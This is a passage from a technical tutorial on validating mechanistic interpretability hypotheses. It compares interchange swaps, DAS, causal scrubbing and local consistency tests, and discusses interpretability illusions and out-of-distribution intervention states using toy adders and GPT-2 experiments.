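An inert subspace would produce a very similar graph. Every language would form its own clique, and there would be no edges between languages. The search would find the most common language first and then the next, and Li and colleagues report that English separated first and Spanish second. Even the low overall score could come from pairs that share a language. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 10% were Spanish-speaking, an inert subspace would pass at least 0.3² + 0.1² = 10% of all swaps, because that is the share of pairs within these two groups.

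The training method makes it more plausible that the subspace is inert, because an inert subspace has a perfect isolation score. Li and colleagues tried to counteract this by sampling pairs about language five times as often as pairs about the other attributes. Examining the network's answers after failed swaps between languages could settle the question. If the network usually still gives the base city's language, the subspace has little effect. If it gives a third language or a meaningless answer, the subspace affects the output, but not as the hypothesis predicts.

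For any group, we can work out how many swaps call for a different value of the variable. If a share q of the group has a particular value, two random members both have that value with probability q². Adding up these probabilities for all the values and subtracting the total from 1 gives the share of swaps that call for a change:

| Group | Values of the variable within the group | Swaps that call for a different value |
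|---|---|---|
| First adder, idle neuron, x + y = 9 | S1 is always 9 | 0% |
| Second adder, neuron with the complete sum, z = 3 | S1 ranges from 0 to 18 | 93% |
| Logic task, o4 false | o5 is true half the time | 50% |
| Logic task, o4 true | o5 is always true | 0% |
| Entity binding, first three statements and last | four positions | 75% if evenly spread |
| English-speaking cities | always English | 0% |

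Where the share is 0%, a perfect score is no evidence for the hypothesis. A high share is necessary but not sufficient, because the rest of the input also has to vary enough to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. In the second adder's group it doesn't, since z is always 3. Of the four groups from Li and colleagues in the table, the entity-binding group is the most informative, because swapping two of its positions should usually change the answer to a particular name, and that name is hard to produce by accident.

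### Testing a group on fresh inputs

The high score within a group is also partly a result of how the search works. The near-clique search stops before the share of joined pairs falls below 98%, so the IIA within any group it returns is at least 98%, even if the groups reflect only chance. Only the size of a group, and whether its boundary holds on new inputs, can count as evidence.

To test the boundary, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to the group without using the results of any swaps on it. Li and colleagues train classifiers for this. One type uses human-readable features, such as the position of the statement in question, and another uses features from a sparse autoencoder.

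In the entity-binding experiment, the classifier based on position selected the first three statements and the last. On unseen prompts that it assigned to the group, the IIA was 90% and 81% of pairs had an edge. The corresponding figures for the classifier based on autoencoder features were 98% and 97%. The group therefore wasn't just an accident of the original sample. Position alone only roughly predicts which prompts belong to it, and something else in the network's activations helps determine whether a swap will work.

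The autoencoder classifier is useful for predicting when the positional hypothesis applies to a new prompt, but it doesn't explain why. The rule based on position is less accurate but easier to understand and dispute. Other researchers could also test the rule on different prompts without the same autoencoder.

Testing on new inputs doesn't help if the variable has the same value in all of them. In the experiment on cities, a classifier predicted group membership with 90% accuracy, but it only had to recognise English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. It could do that from the network's activations even if the aligned subspace had no effect. Swaps among new English-speaking cities would pass as easily as swaps among the original ones. The test therefore needs to include enough swaps that should change the output, and to score them separately.

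A complete result would also give the share of all inputs that the rule selects. The entity-binding rule covers four of the ten positions, or about 40% of prompts if the questions are spread evenly across positions. The positional hypothesis remains unreliable for the other 60%.

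## Causal scrubbing and local consistency tests

Besides swaps, researchers can test a hypothesis on the same data in two other ways. Causal scrubbing makes as many replacements at once as the hypothesis allows, using only those that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. A local consistency test checks the computation one step at a time, using an explicit abstraction map, τ. Each of the three tests misses some false hypotheses that the others detect.

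### Replacing everything that should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable. Suppose the three-digit adder is processing (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6. If H1 affects the output only through x + y, we can replace its value with the one from (0, 3, 8), where x + y is also 3. We can replace H2's value with the one from (7, 5, 3), which has the same z. The hypothesis gives H3 no role, so its value can come from any input. After all three replacements, the output should still be 6.

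The method needs a high-level model and an alignment, but not τ. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. Find the parts of the network that feed directly into the current part.
3. For each one that matters here under the hypothesis, draw a new input that gives the matching high-level variable the same value. Compute the part's activation by repeating steps 2 to 4 for that part and the new input.
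4. Give the remaining parts the activations they have on one randomly drawn input.
5. Compute the output and its loss, a measure of how far it is from the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average loss with that of the original network.

In the adder, step 3 also applies to the digits that feed into H1. After choosing (0, 3, 8), we can take x from any triple that starts with 0, y from any triple with 3 in the middle, and z from any triple. If a trained network's H1 also depended on z in a way that affected the answer, the loss would rise.

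Unlike an ordinary swap, scrubbing also randomises whatever the hypothesis leaves out, so it is better for testing whether an explanation is complete enough to account for the network's performance. Scrubbing doesn't require the high-level model to reproduce the network's output, so researchers can keep inputs that the network gets wrong.

Scrubbing is less suitable for predicting what happens when a variable changes. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on that model. A good score therefore doesn't show that setting S1 to 9 would have the same effect in both models.

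### A separate copy for each path

A neuron often feeds several later parts of a network, and in an ordinary run it sends all of them the same value. Causal scrubbing in effect expands the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the neuron for each path to the output, so each copy can take its value from a different input.

Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. A reaches D by three paths: through B alone, through C alone, and through B and then C. In the original graph, replacing the values of B and C with values from other inputs can make D depend on at most two inputs, because only B and C feed D. In the tree, the copy of B that feeds D is separate from the copy that feeds C, so D can depend on three inputs.

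The tree can be exponentially larger than the graph. If a hypothesis has ten layers of three variables, and each variable depends on all three in the layer before, the earliest layer has 3^10 = 59,049 copies of variables in the tree but only three variables in the graph. Following only a random part of the tree would save time, but it might miss some mistakes that following the full tree would reveal.

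Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Testing the most detailed version involved combining up to 51 inputs in a single run.

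The score was the share of the loss recovered:

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where the shuffled loss comes from randomly reassigning the right answers among the inputs. Adding details about how the first two heads work gave a score of 88%, and adding details about the third instead gave 84%. With both sets of details the score fell to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

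These percentages are hard to interpret. The original network's loss was 0.0003, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 99.97%. If it were this confident on every input and half the sequences were balanced, the shuffled loss would be about 4.1. A model that always gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and so would recover 83%. But a scrubbed network that stayed as confident as the original and got 14% of its answers wrong would recover only 72%. One of the method's creators later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the numbers meant.

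The score is more useful for comparing versions of a hypothesis. Redwood Research studied induction heads in a two-layer language model. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads help the model predict B the next time A appears. The simplest hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss. A version that let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added some other paths for information, recovered 86%.

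### Checking one step at a time

Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* treats an abstraction as a partial description of the algorithm that a network uses, without the irrelevant details. One definition from this line of work is the *locally consistent abstraction*. It uses the same kind of equation as the full claim, but applies it to a single step:

τ( network's next activation ) = high-level model's next value, computed from τ( current activations ).

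A test based on this definition has five steps:

1. Learn a function τ for each intermediate variable. On the output, τ must leave the value unchanged, because otherwise it could map every output to the same value and any hypothesis would pass.
2. Choose a high-level variable and record the activations that feed into its counterpart in the network.
3. Let the network compute the counterpart's activation, then translate the result with τ.
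4. Translate the recorded activations with τ, then let the high-level model compute the variable.
5. Measure the difference, repeat this for every variable, and add up the errors.

The hypothesis passes if some choice of τ makes the two sides agree. For the adder's output, the network computes H1 + H2 = 3 + 3 = 6, and the high-level model gets 6 from S1 = 3 and w = 3.

The local consistency test is better for checking whether the network carries out particular steps, and it also shows which step fails. If every step passed the test for all possible activations, researchers could chain the steps together to establish agreement for the whole computation. Agreement on activations from a dataset doesn't guarantee this, because an intervention at one step can produce combinations of activations that later steps never receive on the data.

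Each check takes little time, but finding τ can be very hard. Suppose a network scrambles its input with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, such as those used in cryptography. If the high-level variable is the original input, τ has to undo the scrambling. A swap test avoids this problem because it copies activations without translating them. When a linear τ is good enough, learning it may add only a modest amount of computation.

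### False hypotheses that pass

Jenner and colleagues compared the three tests. A hypothesis that satisfies the full claim also passes the swap test and the local test. They think there are probably no other such guarantees: for any two of the three tests, some hypothesis passes one and fails the other, and the reverse is also true. Four kinds of faulty hypothesis show the main differences:

| Hypothesis | Swap test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
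|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a false step that never affects the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Copies everything forward | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Makes errors that cancel in the average | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Names one of two duplicate mechanisms | Fails | Fails | Often passes |

The false step passes because swap tests and scrubbing compare only outputs. Suppose we add to the adder's high-level model a variable that is 1 if x is prime and has no effect on the output, and we pair it with the idle neuron H3. Swaps of H3 never change the output, as the hypothesis predicts. But H3 is x + y, and no τ could recover from it whether x is prime, because H3 is 3 on both (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and x is prime only in the first. A local test would therefore reject the variable. If a network's output is constant, a hypothesis could include any imaginary steps and still pass a test of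 outputs.

Comparing outputs can also favour a worse description of a trained network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables can be true. They found that the network does this mostly with 34 neurons in the second layer, which check the formula under different assignments of true and false.

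They then compared two accounts of when these neurons are active. In the simpler one, each neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment on a list. The other uses decision trees, which allow more complicated rules. When they replaced the network's computation up to these neurons with the simpler account, the network's final answer changed on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with at most 1.3% for the decision trees (both with 95% confidence). But the simpler account mispredicted which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. Comparing only the final answers would therefore favor the account that describes the neurons less accurately.

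An explicit τ doesn't always reveal the steps a network takes. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network, first described by Scheurer and colleagues, that takes two positive numbers, computes their reciprocals, and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. The hypothesis that the network compares the original numbers directly passes both scrubbing and the swap test. It also passes with an explicit τ if τ can take reciprocals, but fails if τ must be linear.

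A hypothesis whose high-level variable copies the whole input passes causal scrubbing because it allows no replacements from other inputs. In the adder, 40 inputs have x + y = 3, so the correct hypothesis allows 40 sources for H1 on the input (1, 2, 3). If the high-level variable instead stores all three digits, the only permitted source is (1, 2, 3) itself, so the scrubbed network is identical to the original and gets a perfect score, even though the hypothesis explains nothing. A swap test would reject this hypothesis because a model that only copies its input never computes the sum.

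More sensible hypotheses can have the same problem if the data contain too few matching inputs. Redwood Research's example is a sequence with one particular name at three positions and another at three more, which probably occurs only once in a large collection of web text. Reporting how many different inputs were available for each replacement would show when a high score comes from a lack of alternatives.

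Errors can cancel because scrubbing averages the loss before comparing it. Suppose a network adds three digits and a final number that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. Its average error is 2. Under a false hypothesis that the final number doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that number at random:

- Half the time the replacement is the same, so the error is still 2.
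- A quarter of the time it changes from 1 to −1, which reduces the error to 0.
- A quarter of the time it changes from −1 to 1, which increases the error to 4.

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the two outputs on each input would reveal the mistake, because half of the outputs change. The case for averaging is that a network's behaviour may include random noise that doesn't affect its average performance, and an explanation of that performance shouldn't have to predict the noise.

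Scrubbing can even make a network look better than it is. If two parts of the network always add the same random error to the output, their combined error has four times the variance of each. Sampling the parts from separate inputs reduces this to twice the variance, and the improvement can hide damage elsewhere. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes. An adversary wouldn't help with the network that is always 2 too high. Changes from 1 to −1 remain as common as changes from −1 to 1 no matter how the adversary restricts the replacements for the final number, and the average stays at 2.

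A local consistency test can pass a hypothesis that omits a duplicate mechanism. Suppose an adder outputs ½H1 + H2 + ½H3, where H1 and H3 both hold x + y, and the hypothesis includes only H1 and H2. On (1, 2, 3) the output is 1.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6, which matches what the high-level model computes from H1 and H2, so the local test passes. If we swap in H1 from (4, 5, 6), the network outputs 4.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 9 instead of the predicted 12, so the hypothesis fails. Scrubbing also rejects it, because scrubbing replaces H3 with a value from a random input.

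The local test passes here only if all the activations come from the same input. That version of the test can mislead in the same way as a probe. It would accept the second adder's unused neurons H1 and H3 as S1 and w because they add up to the right answer. Taking each activation from a separate input exposes both mistakes.

Whether the duplicate hypothesis should fail depends on what it's used for. Someone who wants to remove a mechanism needs to know about both copies, but it's less clear that the second copy matters for explaining the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

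### Small errors over many steps

A hypothesis can be almost right at every step and still make useless predictions about the final output. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, which is a pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. The network uses 64-bit numbers, and the high-level model does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers.

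Rounding to 32 bits introduces a relative error of up to about 2^−24, or 0.00000006. A local test starts each step from the network's own state, so errors from one step don't carry over to the next. If each step introduces one rounding error of this size, the errors total about 0.00006 over 1,000 steps. When the two simulations run separately from the same start, the motion amplifies the difference between them. After the difference has doubled 24 times, it is as large as the quantity being simulated, and the final positions no longer agree. The hypothesis therefore does well on a local test but fails swaps and scrubbing.

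The two simulations use the same method, so the local result is more informative for identifying the algorithm. But the test of outputs is a better basis for predicting where the pendulum ends up.

The same problem can arise without chaos. If each of ten steps is independently wrong on 5% of inputs, about 40% of inputs go wrong at some step. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check each component separately and every stretch of the computation that starts at the input. They do both checks in two ways, by comparing internal states through an explicit map and by putting the high-level results back into the network and comparing its output. This takes more work than any one of the three tests, but it can distinguish a bad step from an accumulation of small errors.

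### Replies and later use

A reply from the causal scrubbing side disputed the comparison's description of the tree. According to the reply, the tree is mainly useful because it lets researchers state more precise hypotheses, such as that one attention head matters only to a single later head. The ordinary graph can't express this with replacements, because changing the first head's output changes what every later head receives. Jenner agreed, but was less sure about scrubbing also letting researchers rewrite the network as any graph that computes the same function. After enough rewriting, a hypothesis may no longer be very informative about the original computation.

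The reply also argued that scrubbing could use replacements that change some high-level values. Allowing these would remove the main reason that copying everything forward gets a perfect score. Nobody had yet written up such a version, but Redwood Research had already experimented with relaxing the requirement for an exact match, which is too strict for continuous quantities because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value.

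Some of the method's ideas have spread more widely than the full algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making it common to replace an activation with its value on another input instead of with an average. Causal scrubbing also influenced ACDC, a program that searches for circuits by removing connections that have little effect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit.

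In a later review of the project, one of its creators wrote that few researchers had built on the method, partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. The explanations' poor scores helped convince the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up.

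In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used the two kinds of replacement as a standard for their circuits. They trained language models in which most weights were zero, so that each circuit would be small enough to understand. To test whether activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable, they replaced each activation with one of just two values. This worked on some tasks but not others. Some failures had understandable causes; for example, one activation had three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

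They replaced the activations of the parts that supposedly didn't matter with average values, because the test was much harder to pass with values from random training text. They argue that an unnatural average should hurt the network more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. But averaging also removes variation that could have disrupted the circuit, and they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

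## Swaps that create internal states no input produces

Replacing activations with their averages can put a network into a state that no input produces. Swaps can do the same, even though every value they use comes from an ordinary input.

A swap can create such a state even with the correct alignment of the hand-built adder. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping H1 leaves the three hidden neurons at 9, 3 and 3. Each neuron takes its value on some input, but no input produces this combination, because H1 and H3 both hold x + y and so are always equal. The mismatch is harmless here because the output doesn't depend on H3.

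Erik Jenner and colleagues describe how a mismatch can spread in two stages. First, the swap combines values from different inputs, which can break a relationship that holds in every ordinary run, even though each unit still has a value that it takes on some input. Then a later unit receives the combination and may take a value that no input gives it. If the adder had a later unit that computed H1 − H3, that unit would equal 0 on every input and 6 after this swap. The swap could then change the output through a route that the network doesn't use on any input.

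*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swapping individual coordinates can create new states unless the natural states already include every combination of the values that the coordinates take separately. A disc of radius 1 centred on the origin fails this condition. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes satisfy the condition. Activations in trained networks are usually correlated, so enough swaps will almost always produce some new states.

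### The subspace illusion

Swaps along a direction that mixes several neurons can mislead even when the network doesn't use the variable. Suppose a layer's two activations are (x, 0) on every input, where x is 0 or 1, and the network outputs twice the second activation, so its output is always 0. A swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with (1, 0) as the source and (0, 0) as the base, adds to the base the part of their difference that lies along the diagonal, which is (0.5, 0.5). This produces the state (0.5, 0.5) and an output of 1, which is the source's x.

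The first coordinate varies with x but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Swapping values along the diagonal changes the second coordinate according to the variation in the first, so the diagonal appears to carry x to the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised this objection to subspace swaps, including those that DAS learns. They call the first kind of direction *causally disconnected* and the second kind *dormant*. Their toy network has three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it copies its input. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two neurons, with base x and source x′, gives

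hidden neurons = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = (x′ − x) + x = x′.

Every swap passes, although in normal use the third neuron carries x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in the MLP layers of transformers, which expand the activations and then compress them. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer compresses 3,072 activations to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Many of these may still vary with the feature the researcher is looking for.

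Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences about two people, one of whom is named twice. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the position in this MLP, and for another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

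The main score was the percentage of the network's preference for the right name that a swap removed. On average, no preference remains at 100%, and above 100% the network prefers the wrong name, as it should after a successful swap. The table also gives the percentage of swaps after which the network gave the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
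|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The table reports two checks on each learned direction. The first swaps the whole vector. In the MLP, this slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer as a whole was not passing on the position. The second removes the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. In the MLP, this eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream did well on both checks. No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so for the second check Makelov and colleagues treated a part as disconnected if it doesn't affect where the three main name-copying heads attend.

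They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A learned direction can therefore have a sizeable effect even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

### Why the whole vector is a useful control

*Whose Effect Is It?* gives a general reason for comparing the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole vector. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In the example with two activations, swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1), gives the state (0.5, −0.5) and an output of −1. The effects of swapping along the two diagonals are therefore 1 and −1, which add up to 0, the effect of swapping the whole vector.

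If swapping a learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, the rest of the vector must counteract the direction's effect. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have to lower the effect by about 55 percentage points, from 46.7% to −8%. A larger effect is therefore not a sign that the method has isolated the variable more cleanly.

As on CausalGym, much of the excess comes from training DAS to have a large effect. In one small language model judging film reviews, swapping a single DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

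### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information across neurons, and think a good method should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that testing a direction's parts can lead to rejecting a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, replacing the third neuron's value on a base input of 1 with its value on a source input of 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. But part of that neuron's direction is disconnected from the output, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part, the swap gave only 1.8.

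The same calculation for the suspicious diagonal gives 2.6, so the accepted direction does worse on the test than the suspicious one. The numbers also depend on whether we rescale the direction after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, both directions give 5. The test doesn't pick out the third neuron with or without rescaling. Swapping the whole vector also gives 5, so that doesn't help either.

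Wu and colleagues trace this to the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the first two neurons by 45 degrees, the toy network computes x − x + x, and either positive term could count as carrying the input. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in their toy network. But in a transformer, the same change of coordinates would have to mix activations from the MLP and the residual stream, which are separate components.

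The two groups also disagree about what the GPT-2 result shows. The network gets 91.6% of the sentences right, but swaps along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of its answers. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. They point out that if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference for it would disappear without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with effects of this size could therefore change the answer together.

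Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got closely matching results, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Anyone who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, so this experiment doesn't show that the illusion can produce a high IIA in a real network.

A second experiment came closer to showing this. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions along which a swap changed the model's factual answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although swapping the whole MLP vector had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

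### Measuring divergence

Grant and colleagues compared the states that interventions produce with natural ones. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. They also measured each state's distance from its nearest natural neighbours, its distance from a flat surface fitted through those neighbours, and how common similar states were. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states.

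They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- adding the average difference between two groups of states
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder
- swapping with a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap.

All three methods produced states that diverged from the natural ones by more than the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some divergence is harmless.

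Divergence has no effect on the output if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, like the mismatch in H3. It can also be harmless in a direction that the network uses. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, changing it from 1 to 3 leaves the output the same, even though it may create a combination that no input produces. The divergence could still affect a claim about individual steps inside those layers.

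Divergence is misleading when the expected output comes from a route that normally plays no part. In one of their examples, the answer depends on the sign of

h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4.

On every input, h1 and h2 are equal and cancel out, so the output depends on h3 and h4. Suppose the base has hidden values (1, 1, 1, 1) and output 1, and the source has hidden values (3, 3, −1, −1) and output −1. Swapping only h2 from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes the output to −1, as if h2 determined the output. The reverse swap gives 1, so h2 passes every swap between these two inputs.

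Swapping the whole vector also gives the source's answer, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Swapping h1 alone would, because it raises the output from 1 to 3, away from the source's answer. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation like this unlikely in practice.

An intervention can also work in the contexts tested and fail in others. In another of their toy networks, the network normally never answers C while a context value is below 1. After an intervention meant to change the answer from B to A, it answers A when the context value is below 0.75, as intended, but C when the value is higher. A test set with only context values below 0.75 would miss this. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that later layers don't ignore and repeating interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does both, and notes that unchanged behaviour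 can't rule out dormant effects.

### Keeping swapped states closer to natural ones

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they find natural inputs with the variable values that the swap should produce, average the network's states on those inputs, and penalise the distance between the swapped state and this average. In the adder, a swap of S1 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should give S1 = 9 and w = 3, so (4, 5, 3) is a suitable input.

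A small penalty reduced divergence in a language model without lowering the IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, one alignment was trained on the usual objective and another on the penalty alone, applied only to the relevant dimensions. The earth mover's distance along those dimensions was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the penalty, and both alignments had an IIA of at least 99.7%. Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes outside their training data.

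The remedy requires natural inputs with the right combination of values. The language model's dataset contained few of these, so Grant and colleagues generated more. If two variables always vary together, such inputs may not exist. The penalty reduces both harmless and misleading divergence, and even a small remaining divergence could activate an unused route.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses a stricter method, fitting a curved surface to natural activations and moving states only along that surface. If the fitted surface is accurate, this avoids the unnatural states that a straight line between two natural ones would cross.

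### A test with planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps use the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to one with 7 billion parameters. The pathways didn't change the models' behavior on any of the test prompts, but unusual internal states could activate them. If switching the pathways off reversed a swap's result, the swap had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

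DAS often found the planted pathways. In tests where these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on the pathways when the task was choosing between "he" and "she". When the task was matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model.

Liu and Chen then tested whether measures could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. Each score below is the chance that a measure ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

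| Measure | Some neurons leave their usual range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural states at the swap | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect lost when later neurons must stay in their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Same, after moving later states towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance measured at the swap was often worse than guessing at distinguishing planted pathways from genuine swaps. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, typical-looking change to the state, while a genuine swap often has to move the state further. Checking later neurons worked much better, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination of values was new.

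Simple rules based on distance can label genuine swaps as harmful. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a state if its distance from the average natural state exceeds 2, after adjusting for how much the activations vary and correlate. It then labels the divergence harmful if the swap has at least 10% of the full effect, but a genuine swap should also have a large effect. The distance threshold also needs to depend on the number of activations. For 768 activations that follow a normal distribution, even a typical natural state has a distance of about 28.

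A penalty on later layers worked better. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS when the activations after the swap differed from those in natural runs with the same answer. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that depended on visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also barred DAS from the directions the model really used, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still went through the planted pathways.

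In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The main exception was the largest model when DAS had to avoid the most important directions, where the check flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task as suspicious. The same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in the models with visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The low rates are therefore good evidence that interventions in these models and tasks rarely succeed by pushing neurons outside their usual ranges, but almost no evidence that they don't succeed through unusual combinations.

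### Whether unusual states should count as evidence

If a hypothesis is only about how a network handles real inputs, one can argue for ignoring states that no input produces. This would exclude tests the network fails as well as tests it passes. The adder with a spare copy of its input outputs 0 when its hidden neurons conflict with the copy, but they never conflict on a real input. Someone who cares only about real inputs could reasonably say that it adds the digits as the high-level model describes.

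But excluding every unusual state would also exclude some of the most informative swaps. In the first adder, H1 and H3 are equal on every ordinary input, so only a swap that makes them differ can show which one the network uses. Similarly, the two-bit network's mixed hidden states show how it would respond if its two copies of a bit differed.

How much an unusual state matters therefore depends on the claim. Liu and Chen accept that a hidden pathway may not be a problem for someone who claims only that a direction is sufficient to control the output, but it is a problem for a claim about the mechanism the network normally uses. Jenner similarly notes that researchers who plan to edit activations have a strong reason to test what such edits do, but that it is much less clear which test is best for predicting a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

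A possible compromise is to accept an unusual combination of values at the swap if everything that affects the output afterwards looks ordinary. The correct swap in the adder meets this condition because the only oddity is in a neuron that doesn't affect the output. The diagonal swap in Makelov and colleagues' toy network fails it because the second neuron, which directly affects the output, changes from 0 to another value.

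The compromise can still let through a false hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues describe *parasite features*, which combine a direction the network doesn't use with one it always uses. Suppose an idle neuron is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one, while another coordinate is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one and determines the verb. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman" produces (0, 1), so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The verb seems to depend on gender, although it never does on real sentences. The only unusual value is the 0 in the idle neuron, since the coordinate that determines the verb has the same value as for any plural subject. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real language models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit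 addition, using linear alignment maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

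## When the alignment map is too flexible

Parasite features can arise when the alignment map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues allowed the map to be any invertible function. They proved that if a network and a high-level model both solve a task, and a few other conditions hold, some such map makes every swap pass. A network that adds three digits x, y and z from left to right would then also count as computing x − z, then y + 2z, then the sum of the two.

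### Five assumptions

The high-level model has to solve the task. The theorem also makes five assumptions, most of them about the network:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but vectors of real numbers don't.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
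3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has enough room. Each high-level variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that fits the high-level model's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
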